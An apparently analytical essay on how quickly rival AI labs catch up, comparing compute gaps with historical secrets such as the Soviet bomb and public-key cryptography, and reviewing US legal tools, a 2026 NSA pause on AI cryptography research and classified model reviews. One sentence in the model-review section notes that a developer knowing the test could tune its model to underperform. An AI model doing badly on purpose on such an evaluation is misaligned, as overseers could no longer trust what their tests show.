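Even when a lab has clearly produced its own proof, it can be hard to establish that the work was independent, because news of someone else's progress may have led the lab to choose the problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The work used about 10,000 AI agents over 88 hours, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster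 and Levent Alpöge had been working on related problems. OpenAI denied Buckmaster's account of how its work began, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all the allegations about the proof's origins.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have refuted the hypothesis independently, but the ability to build a model that can refute it may still have spread between them. Each lab could have used methods it learned through papers, new hires and informal conversations. The near-ties are good evidence that two labs with similar resources stay close together, but weak evidence about a lab with a tenth of the compute and no access to those conversations.

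### Why copying does not close the gap

Only 14 to 23 days separated some American models. Ho allows three months for a new training run, which should be the minimum lag even for a rival that knows everything the leader knows. In those cases the follower must have started its run before the leader's release, or have needed only the last stage of training, which took DeepSeek less than 12 days for R1. A follower that matches a new model within weeks has therefore mostly been doing its own work in parallel.

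The larger obstacle is compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute might make up the difference, and doubts they are enough.

A rival lab could invent better methods than the leader, but the richer lab can try more ideas, because most of the compute at AI labs goes to experiments, many of which test whether an idea still works at large scale. Some inventions, such as Google's Transformer, also help more as a model gets bigger.

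A rival lab could copy the leader's methods, but the leader can also copy the rival's. Copying also seems to leave much of the research undone. MiniMax and Z.ai use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could just copy a working method.

Distillation is the only one of the three that clearly helps the poorer lab more, but a several-fold saving in compute doesn't close a tenfold gap. Ho concludes that followers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though a large breakthrough in methods could change this.

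A follower can fail to reach the frontier and still be only months behind it. Let effective compute be a lab's compute multiplied by how efficiently it uses it, and suppose it grows at the same rate for leader and follower. Then

lag in months = 12 × log(follower's deficit) / log(yearly growth)

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a follower with a tenfold deficit is 12 months behind. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of three, the remaining deficit is about 3.3-fold and the lag is 12 × log(3.3) / log(10), or a little over six months. That is close to the measured lag of open-weight models in early 2026, but the tenfold growth rate is only a round number used for illustration. With fivefold growth, the lag would be nine months.

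The formula also helps answer the best-known objection to Ho's argument. In Interconnects, Lambert finds it surprising that closed models did not pull further ahead from the second half of 2025, given how much more compute their developers had. He suggests this may be because each equal gain in performance requires multiplying compute again. If so, we should expect a constant tenfold deficit in compute to produce a constant lag. The objection would be much stronger if the deficit had grown while the lag stayed the same. Ho guesses that the overall deficit has not changed much, but finds that the gap in training compute has widened somewhat, so this explanation doesn't fit perfectly.

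Other evidence counts against a strict link between compute and rank. The best models are not always the ones with the most training compute, and Ho thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. R1 matched o1 at maths with perhaps a tenth of the compute, and Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly came within 64 days of the frontier on one index. The R1 and Kimi results show that a poorer lab can come very close on particular tests for a time, but not that it can keep up generally.

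A lack of users, as well as a lack of compute, may slow a rival lab. Interconnects argues that reinforcement learning has made real users more valuable, because a lab can train on their tasks and feedback. A closed lab whose coding agent many people use every day would have a supply of tasks that a rival can't get from a paper.

Whether followers stay this close depends largely on chips and money. Ho thinks the gap between the US and China is unlikely to narrow much before 2028 or 2029, because export controls restrict Chinese purchases and domestic chip production is hard to expand quickly. In the meantime, Chinese labs can rent compute abroad or use smuggled chips. Interconnects predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will run into funding trouble, perhaps from late 2026, and that the effect on their models would show three to nine months later. A lab with ten times the compute can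 also run far more AI systems as researchers, and if these speed up its work, its lead in capability could grow even if its lead in compute does not.

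## How long did weapons and codebreaking secrets hold?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. That lag of just over four years is far longer than any recent one between AI labs. Most of it went into finding uranium and building reactors, rather than overcoming wartime secrecy. Soviet physicists understood much of the science before 1945, and spies brought them a good deal of the rest.

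### The dates

The table counts from the first American test of each kind of weapon to each rival's first test.

| Weapon | Country | First test | Years after the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 16 July 1945 | – |
| | Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 4.1 |
| | Britain | 3 October 1952 | 7.2 |
| | France | 13 February 1960 | 14.6 |
| | China | 16 October 1964 | 19.3 |
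| Thermonuclear bomb | United States | 1 November 1952 | – |
| | Soviet Union, layered design | 12 August 1953 | 0.8 |
| | Soviet Union, two-stage design | 22 November 1955 | 3.1 |

British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war, yet Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union did, so a lack of knowledge about how to build one was evidently not Britain's main obstacle.

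A thermonuclear bomb uses a fission explosion to make light atoms fuse. The Soviet device of 1953 wrapped layers of fusion fuel around a fission core and got most of its energy from fission. In the Soviet bomb of 1955, a fission stage compressed a separate fusion stage, as in the American device of 1952, so three years is the better estimate of how long the Soviets took to match the American design. The argument for using 1953 instead is that an aircraft could have carried the Soviet device, while the American one was the size of a small building.

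Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes the hydrogen bomb as largely a Soviet achievement, unlike the fission bomb. So the Soviet Union had less stolen information to work from on the hydrogen bomb, yet it caught up somewhat faster. By then it had reactors, uranium mines and a weapons laboratory.

### What filled the four Soviet years

In 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. They built on a paper Rudolf Peierls had published openly. Peierls and Otto Frisch, both refugees in Britain, had used the same paper to reach a similar conclusion in secret. The British government's report on their idea reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, but nobody there acted on it. The German army was approaching, and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria,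 suspected a trap.

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Stalin approved a small atomic project in September 1942, and by early 1945 it employed perhaps 1,000 people. That May, Beria and the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, asked for another 400. Despite years of stolen reports, Stalin turned it into a crash programme only after the bombing of Hiroshima had publicly demonstrated the weapon. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people.

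About half of those people were mining or looking for uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. According to Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had secured 97 percent of the world's known supply. The shortage also limited the choice of reactor. The New York Review of Books explains that a graphite reactor needed more uranium than the Soviets could obtain, while a heavy-water reactor needed less uranium but more heavy water than they had.

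A Soviet search party found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Khariton recalled that Kurchatov thought the find saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large uranium deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, which supplied much of the early programme.

The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, four years after the first American one (2 December 1942). The Americans tested a bomb 31 months after their reactor started, and the Soviets took 32 months. So the four-year lag already existed when the Soviet reactor started, and it barely changed afterwards, even though the Soviets had a detailed American design to work from.

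### What espionage saved

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviets "really detailed information on the design of the bombs", Holloway says in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*. Kurchatov wrote that espionage had let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases". Holloway roughly estimates that it saved months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). He thinks the Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly.

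MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* says historians credit espionage with saving the Soviet Union one to two years. It is a popular account and so a weak source for a number, but the estimate fits the dates of the Soviet tests. The second Soviet bomb, whose design owed more to Soviet physicists, exploded in September 1951, 25 months after the first. By then the physicists had learned from building the first bomb, but they had also spent time copying the American design for it.

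Gordin's account leaves less room for a large saving, because it makes uranium and heavy industry the factors that slowed the Soviets most. A country can test a bomb only when it has both the material and a design:

test date = the later of (plutonium ready, design ready)

If the plutonium could not have been ready before August 1949, and the design would have taken until August 1950 without Fuchs, then the stolen design brought the test forward by one year, even if it saved the designers three years of work. Spies also reported on American production, so they may have sped up Soviet plutonium production as well.

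If the estimate of one to two years is about right, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. The first four years would have passed even without perfect secrecy, at least given the uranium and industry Stalin had in 1945.

American officials expected the Soviets to take much longer to build a bomb. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that they would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz guessed five years. In September 1948, the CIA said the most probable date was mid-1953. Gordin notes that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew about the uranium supply and correctly identified the obstacles, but he underestimated how much Stalin would sacrifice to overcome them.

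### Stealth aircraft: stolen plans, slow copies

China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter was slow even though a great deal of information leaked. A Soviet physicist had published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and China obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs, from Pentagon servers between 2007 and 2011.

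The F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed 12 years later, in 2017. Andrea and Mauro Gilli judged the J-20 still inferior in 2019 because radar could detect it too easily from the side and rear, its flight-control software had faults, and its engines were too weak. China had spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015 without solving the engine problem.

The Gillis point out that China had still not caught up more than twenty years after starting its project in the late 1990s. Despite the stolen plans, China needed about as long as the United States, whose project had also taken about twenty years. The same was true of the Soviet bomb after 1946.

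Rivals used to copy major weapons faster. Britain's *Dreadnought* made every existing battleship obsolete in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships within three to five years. The Gillis attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has around 300,000 today. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-22 runs on 1.7 million. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

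Much of the skill needed to get such details right is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. The United States lost some of this skill when almost everyone who knew how to make a warhead material code-named Fogbank left. Remaking the material took ten years and more than $90 million.

But the two cases also differ in how prepared the rival was. Germany already had Krupp, whose armour plate was better than Britain's, whereas China's aircraft industry had been building Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. A better-prepared rival might have copied the F-22 sooner. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis also answer Robert Farley's objection that China was ahead of every country except the United States. They reply that second place is worth little when a small flaw makes an aircraft visible. China has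 since put the J-20 into large-scale production with Chinese engines, so their 2019 assessment probably overstates the present gap.

AI labs also have tacit knowledge, such as which experiments failed. But DeepSeek, working without a blueprint, matched o1 at mathematics 130 days after OpenAI revealed the approach. That is closer to the German experience than to the Chinese one.

### Public-key cryptography

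Secrets that consist only of ideas are a closer match for AI research methods, because a better algorithm doesn't require uranium or jet engines. Two such secrets from cryptography have well-documented dates.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proved in an internal report that this was unnecessary in principle. The recipient could give everyone a key for encoding messages and keep the decoding key private. Ellis's proof used impossibly large tables, and GCHQ took almost four years to find a practical method.

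Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, describes it in a few lines. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number M and sends back

C = M^N mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. With P = 3 and Q = 5, N is 15, and the message 2 becomes 2^15 mod 15 = 8. The recipient, who knows the two primes, works out that M must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 (because 8^3 does) and also when divided by 3 (because 8 does). The only number below 15 that fits is 2. An eavesdropper who sees only N must first split it into its factors, which is very hard when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

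Outsiders rediscovered all of this within a few years:

| Idea | Known in secret | Published | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | January 1970 (Ellis) | June 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 6.4 |
| A practical method using prime factors | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 3.4 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 to August 1976 (Williamson) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 0.2 to 2.8 |

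The last lag is uncertain because Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ wrote up the final version of his scheme long after he thought of it. His first paper on a related method dates from January 1974.

Researchers outside GCHQ started later but took less time to find a working method. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method. A team at MIT found essentially the same method, now called RSA, ten months after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the general idea. Any mathematician could work on the published problem, while only cleared staff could work on GCHQ's version.

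GCHQ, too, overestimated how long its secret would last. In July 1976 Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work. The pair had a working scheme a month later, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA). That October an NSA official filed a memorandum titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

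GCHQ kept secret for 27 years, until 1997, that it had got there first. But it was the only one to have the ideas for between a few months and six and a half years, and only that period is a lag in the sense used for AI.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The other idea, now called differential cryptanalysis, is a powerful way to attack ciphers, and it stayed hidden for far longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Its designers knew of the attack by 1974 and built DES to resist it.

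The attack compares the encryption of two messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes secret key bits into a message with an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If a and b are parts of the two messages and k is part of the key, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs without knowing the key. DES then passes the result through small lookup tables, each turning six bits into four. An ideal table would spread the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference evenly, two to each of the 16 possible output differences. In one DES table, eight of the 32 pairs with the difference 110100 produce the same output difference. An attacker can follow such likely differences through the cipher's 16 rounds and, with enough messages, deduce bits of the key.

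IBM's team chose tables that kept these patterns weak. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, recalls in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that after discussions with the NSA, it was decided not to publish the design criteria because they would have revealed the attack and weakened America's lead in cryptography. He does not mention a legal order.

In 1988, outsiders used part of differential cryptanalysis to attack a Japanese cipher. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) described the full technique in July 1990. It broke a version of DES cut to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. The complete 16-round cipher was much harder to break, and even Biham and Shamir's improved attack needed about 2^47 (some 140 trillion) messages chosen by the attacker.

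The lag was therefore about 16 years, the longest of these cases, even though using the idea took little more than a computer. IBM's designers kept quiet for another two years. The secret also survived the publication of DES itself, which let anyone study the lookup tables from 1977. Some researchers worked out several of the design rules from the tables, while others suspected that the unexplained tables hid a deliberate weakness.

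### What carries over to AI?

Compute is the closest counterpart in AI to uranium and reactors, and a lack of it already holds followers back whether or not they know the leader's methods. Groves's attempt to corner the world's uranium was more like American export controls on chips than like classification. It slowed the Soviets, but uranium proved fairly common once Stalin assigned enough people to look for it. Advanced chips are harder to replace than ore. Because control of uranium contributed to the Soviet delay, the four years of the atomic monopoly are a poor guide to what secrecy about AI methods could achieve.

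Cryptography better supports the case for classification, since both secrets lasted years without an industrial barrier to protect them. But hardly anyone outside government worked on the subject in the early 1970s, and nobody had told outsiders that there was anything to find. AI labs usually advertise their results, as OpenAI did with o1, and many well-funded rivals then look for the method.

The number of rivals matters a great deal. Suppose that one outside group working on a problem has the same small chance of solving it every month and needs 77 months on average, about as long as GCHQ had Ellis's idea to itself. If several such groups work independently,

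average wait for the first success = average wait for one group / number of groups

With ten independent groups, the average wait drops to under eight months. Real labs read the same papers and tend to get stuck in the same places, so ten of them would take longer on average. The calculation also gives the wait for the first rival to succeed, not for a particular one such as a Chinese lab.

The comparison is weaker still because AI labs sell their models, whereas the United States did not sell atomic bombs to the public. IBM did sell DES, but the cipher's output did not teach customers how to break ciphers, so IBM could keep that knowledge secret. An AI lab can't separate its product from its knowledge as cleanly, because rivals can distil any model it sells.

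AI is also easier to copy than an aircraft. China could not turn fifty terabytes of aircraft data into an F-22 because it still needed factories and skilled workers. Stolen model weights can be used without a factory. Stolen training methods are more like the aircraft plans, but software requires no physical assembly, and a lab can test a change in hours or days.

These cases are also famous, which makes them a biased sample. Historians would probably not have written about a secret that rivals rediscovered within weeks, so the typical secret may have held for less time than these did. However, the most durable secrets may still be secret. Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether their attack on DES was the strongest that IBM's team had known, and he refused to answer (*Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, 1993).

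## What can a government classify in AI research, and has it tried?

GCHQ could keep public-key cryptography to itself because everyone who knew about it worked for the British government. Private companies do most frontier AI research, with their own money and staff, and American law gives the government much less power over what they know. Several legal tools reach private research, but each has a large gap:

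| Tool | When it applies | Reach over privately funded AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | The government owns, produced, commissioned or controls the information | Little, unless the lab did the work for the government |
| Atomic Energy Act | The information concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear material | Full, but only on that subject |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Someone applies for a patent | Full, but a lab can avoid it by not applying |
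| Export controls | Listed technology goes abroad or to a foreign national | Broad, but Americans can go on sharing it with each other |
| Contract or voluntary agreement | A lab or an employee signs or consents | Whatever the parties agree |

The US government seems to have relied on the last of these in 2026, when it wanted to restrict AI companies' findings about encryption.

### The ownership test

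*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the general rules for classification. An official with classification authority can classify information only if it falls into one of eight categories and the official can describe the damage that disclosure could cause to national security. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it.

AI research easily fits the order's categories, which include cryptology, the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The obstacle is ownership. If Anthropic used its own money to discover a better way to train models, an official could probably describe the damage from China learning of it, but the method would belong to Anthropic. The government would also struggle to claim "control" of the method, because the order defines control as the originating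 agency's power to regulate access to information, and no agency originated this method.

Different rules would apply if the Pentagon had paid for the work. A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. But a defence contract does not give the government power to classify the lab's other research.

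The order exempts basic research from classification only if it is "not clearly related to the national security", and an official could argue that a method for training better hacking models is clearly related. Obama also barred officials from classifying information to restrain competition, and told them not to classify it if they have significant doubt about the need to.

Once the government has classified something, the restriction can last far longer than any lag between rival AI labs. Classification lasts 10 years by default, and an official can set a period of up to 25. Information also stays classified after a leak. If someone gave a classified training method to a newspaper, cleared researchers would still have to treat it as secret.

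### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act covers information whether or not the government owns it. Congress passed the first version in 1946 and the present one in 1954. Under the Act, all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material, or using that material to generate energy is "Restricted Data" until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. The government reads the Act as barring even a physicist who works out a bomb design at home from publishing it.

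The same reading would presumably cover a bomb design that an AI model wrote, but not how the developer trained the model. Congress could create a similar category for AI, but it would be hard to define because a technique that makes a model better at hacking may also make it better at bookkeeping, whereas few people need to know how to make plutonium.

It is also unclear whether the courts would accept such a law, because the main test of the nuclear law ended without a final ruling. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine in Wisconsin, was about to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by freelance writer Howard Morland. Morland had no clearance and had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued, and a federal judge, Robert Warren, stopped publication on 9 March and granted a longer injunction on 26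 March. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build the weapon sooner.

On 16 September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that revealed much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, before the appeals court had ruled, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

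The injunction lasted 192 days and ended because an outsider had published similar material. The lawsuit may also have helped foreign weapons designers, since the government was unlikely to sue over an article that was badly wrong.

### Patents, exports and promises

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can impose secrecy on an inventor who has never worked for the government. Under *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the act's central section, the patent office shows defence agencies any application whose disclosure it thinks might harm national security. If an agency agrees, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed every year, and in a war or a declared national emergency it continues without renewal. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim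 compensation.

This power depends on a patent application. A lab that keeps its training recipe as a trade secret never files one, so the patent office never sees the recipe.

Export controls depend on who receives the information. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends listed technology abroad, and it counts disclosure to most foreign nationals inside the United States as an export. It exempts published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A lab that hides its methods gets neither exemption, so the government can control a secretive lab more easily than an open one. But the technology has to be on the list. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most capable closed models to the list, but not the knowledge of how to build them. In May the Trump administration announced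 that it would withdraw the rule.

Strict export controls would disrupt a lab with many foreign researchers almost as much as classification would. They would do little to stop an American engineer from taking restricted knowledge to another American lab.

An agreement can restrict more than classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court sided with the CIA against Frank Snepp, a former officer who had promised to submit his writing for review but published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but Snepp still had to hand over the profits. An agency might want researchers to hold security clearances partly because it is easier to enforce a promise than to persuade a judge to stop a publication, as the government had to in the *Progressive* case.

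### Cryptographers and the NSA around 1980

The NSA tried several of these tools on academic cryptographers after Diffie and Hellman published their work in 1976. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' association, that cryptography papers might violate arms export rules. The NSA said Meyer had written as a private citizen. Stanford's lawyers were confident they could defend Hellman but less sure they could defend his students, so Hellman presented the students' papers for them at a conference that October.

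In 1978 the patent office imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by private inventors in Seattle. It lifted both within months, after protests. That year the Justice Department's lawyers advised that using the arms export rules to require a license for publishing privately developed cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional.

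The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. Davida was the only member to dissent. Some researchers took part, but the field kept growing. The review also could not bind anyone abroad, including the outsiders who were working in Israel when they published differential cryptanalysis in 1990.

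The government's attempts to control encryption products failed too. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted communications while government agencies held spare keys. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it and that the administration eventually abandoned the chip. During the 1990s, the government also failed to stop strong encryption programs from spreading abroad.

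### The encryption findings of 2026

The latest attempt began in private, probably in the summer of 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

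*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites two people familiar with the matter who said all three companies did pause. One of the two sources said Anthropic had been on hold since October. Google's research nearly stopped in November. The report gives no date for OpenAI, and VandeHei was unsure whether every lab had complied.

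The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Such a team would work much like a classified project, even if the government had classified nothing.

According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information first reported at the end of November that OpenAI had kept its AI away from code-breaking mathematics. The New York Times reported the NSA's request on 3 December, and Axios and Reuters added more details on 6 December.

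By then, the government had gone public itself. On 2 December the NSA, the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly disclosed that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, and said the government saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the government's call. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), a cryptographer called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

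Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings did not affect the new post-quantum standards or put the public in immediate danger. The companies had promptly reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and tightened security around their strongest models. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

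Without those dates, outsiders can't calculate how far apart the two discoveries were. But two labs made them within a few months, which suggests that a third lab with comparable models could do the same.

The next day Reuters reported on NSA proposals to require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. The proposals would also give the agency a first look at any significant findings from code-breaking with AI, and require companies to limit how far their customers could use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. The NSA had shown the proposals to the companies. Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

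The legal basis is also unclear. The findings fall under cryptology, but the companies seem to have made them on their own account, so the ownership test in Executive Order 13526 would be hard to meet. No public source shows that the government formally classified them. It may not have needed to, since the companies were willing to cooperate, at least for a time. A firm that sells to the government and wants its next model approved has good reasons to agree to such a request.

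### Was the pause a good idea?

The best argument for secrecy here is that it is temporary. An attacker who learns of a weakness can exploit it until defenders replace the affected encryption, after which the knowledge is much less useful. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones sooner. If the findings stay secret until then, the companies will have lost little by withholding them.

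OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that code-breaking was a huge national security issue and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

But secrecy can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and will decrypt later, and Castro notes that the NSA has warned of adversaries collecting such messages. Every capable lab also learned from the warning that there was something to find, much as labs did when OpenAI announced o1. Within two days, experts were using the wording of the government's advice to try to infer which algorithms the findings affected.

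Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies could do the research that American ones couldn't. He said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, even though both had reportedly stopped the research. They argued that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that cryptographers come to trust a system only after many attempts to break it have failed.

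This objection is strong if the NSA wants a permanent monopoly, but weaker if it wants several months to replace vulnerable systems, because a foreign lab would still need a strong enough model and the idea of using it this way.

Anthropic also lost nearly two months of work to the pause, according to one of Reuters' sources, who noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If that figure held for cryptography, and if the pause did not slow Chinese labs, Anthropic would have lost about two thirds of its lead.

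That is probably too pessimistic. The 90-day figure is close to the lag on a general index, and Chinese models have tended to be further behind in advanced mathematics. Anthropic also kept improving its models during the pause, and a better model might quickly make up the lost work. But the calculation shows how a rule meant to preserve a lead can shorten it by stopping the leader's research. A rule that only kept the research secret would let the leader continue.

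Clearances would let some research continue but exclude many of the people who do it. American AI companies employ foreign experts all over the world, and would have to seek exemptions or reserve the work for Americans. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own findings.

Outsiders also had trouble judging how worried to be. Soghoian complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that academic cryptographers had largely gone quiet and that, as far as he understood, those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. NIST, the civilian standards agency, issued a short statement that named no algorithms. Bitcoin fell sharply, since it depends on cryptography. Soghoian feared that frightened organisations would rush to replace their encryption without proper testing and knock out important systems.

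The NSA also has conflicting roles, because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. Seeing every important finding first would help it do both, and it might prefer to exploit a weakness for a while before anyone fixed it. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, but nobody without access to classified information can tell. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in such decisions. The agency's history gives little reason for confidence. Castro recalls that it secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys, which NIST withdrew after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

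On balance, the case for keeping the details secret for a few months looks good, because publishing them would help attackers before most defenders could respond. The case for halting the research is much weaker, because the government has published no evidence that the pause slowed anyone except the companies that agreed to it.

### Results, not methods

In this episode, the labs had used their models on mathematical problems, and the government wanted to control who saw the answers. The secrecy did not extend to methods of building AI, and none of the reported proposals would stop a lab from publishing how it trains its models or an engineer from taking that knowledge to a competitor.

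A result of this kind is easier to restrict than a training method. The lab can limit knowledge of it to a small team, doesn't need it to run its business, and can prevent customers from extracting it by not releasing the model that found it. By contrast, hundreds of people may work with a training method every day, and the lab sells the model it produces.

But a result can also be easier to rediscover, because a rival that builds an equally capable model by its own methods may get the same answer without any leak. The government could therefore keep these findings secret and still lose its advantage as soon as a foreign lab's models became good enough. How long that takes depends on the ordinary lag between labs, which restrictions on cryptographic findings do not affect.

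The episode therefore shows that leading American labs will report a dangerous discovery and probably stop work when the government asks, but it provides no evidence that they would accept security clearances for their whole research staff, or that the government could require them to.

### Secret reviews of new models

The US government also reviews new models before release, partly under secret rules. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to the model before they release it even to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

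Participation is officially voluntary, but in practice it looks more like a de facto licensing system, as Conner (2026) calls it in *The Many Open Questions*. As of mid-October, the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer could share a covered model with a foreign government. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

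The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the role of the NSA's director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and cleared staff and take no money from AI developers. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

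There are good reasons to keep parts of such a test secret. A developer that knew the questions could tune its model to do badly on them, and a list of hacking tasks that worry the NSA would help hackers. Neither reason applies to the criteria for trusted partners.

The review restricts models but not research. It can delay a model's release by a month or more, which also delays distillation, but the developer's methods can still spread through its staff and papers. The delay also makes rivals look closer than they are, as happens whenever a developer's internal models get further ahead of its released ones.

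### China's draft list and Anthropic's black ink

China has gone further than the United States in proposing controls on AI methods themselves. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it would restrict, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers running a restricted model abroad but does not cover foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or a programming interface.

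The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. This leaves a large gap, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

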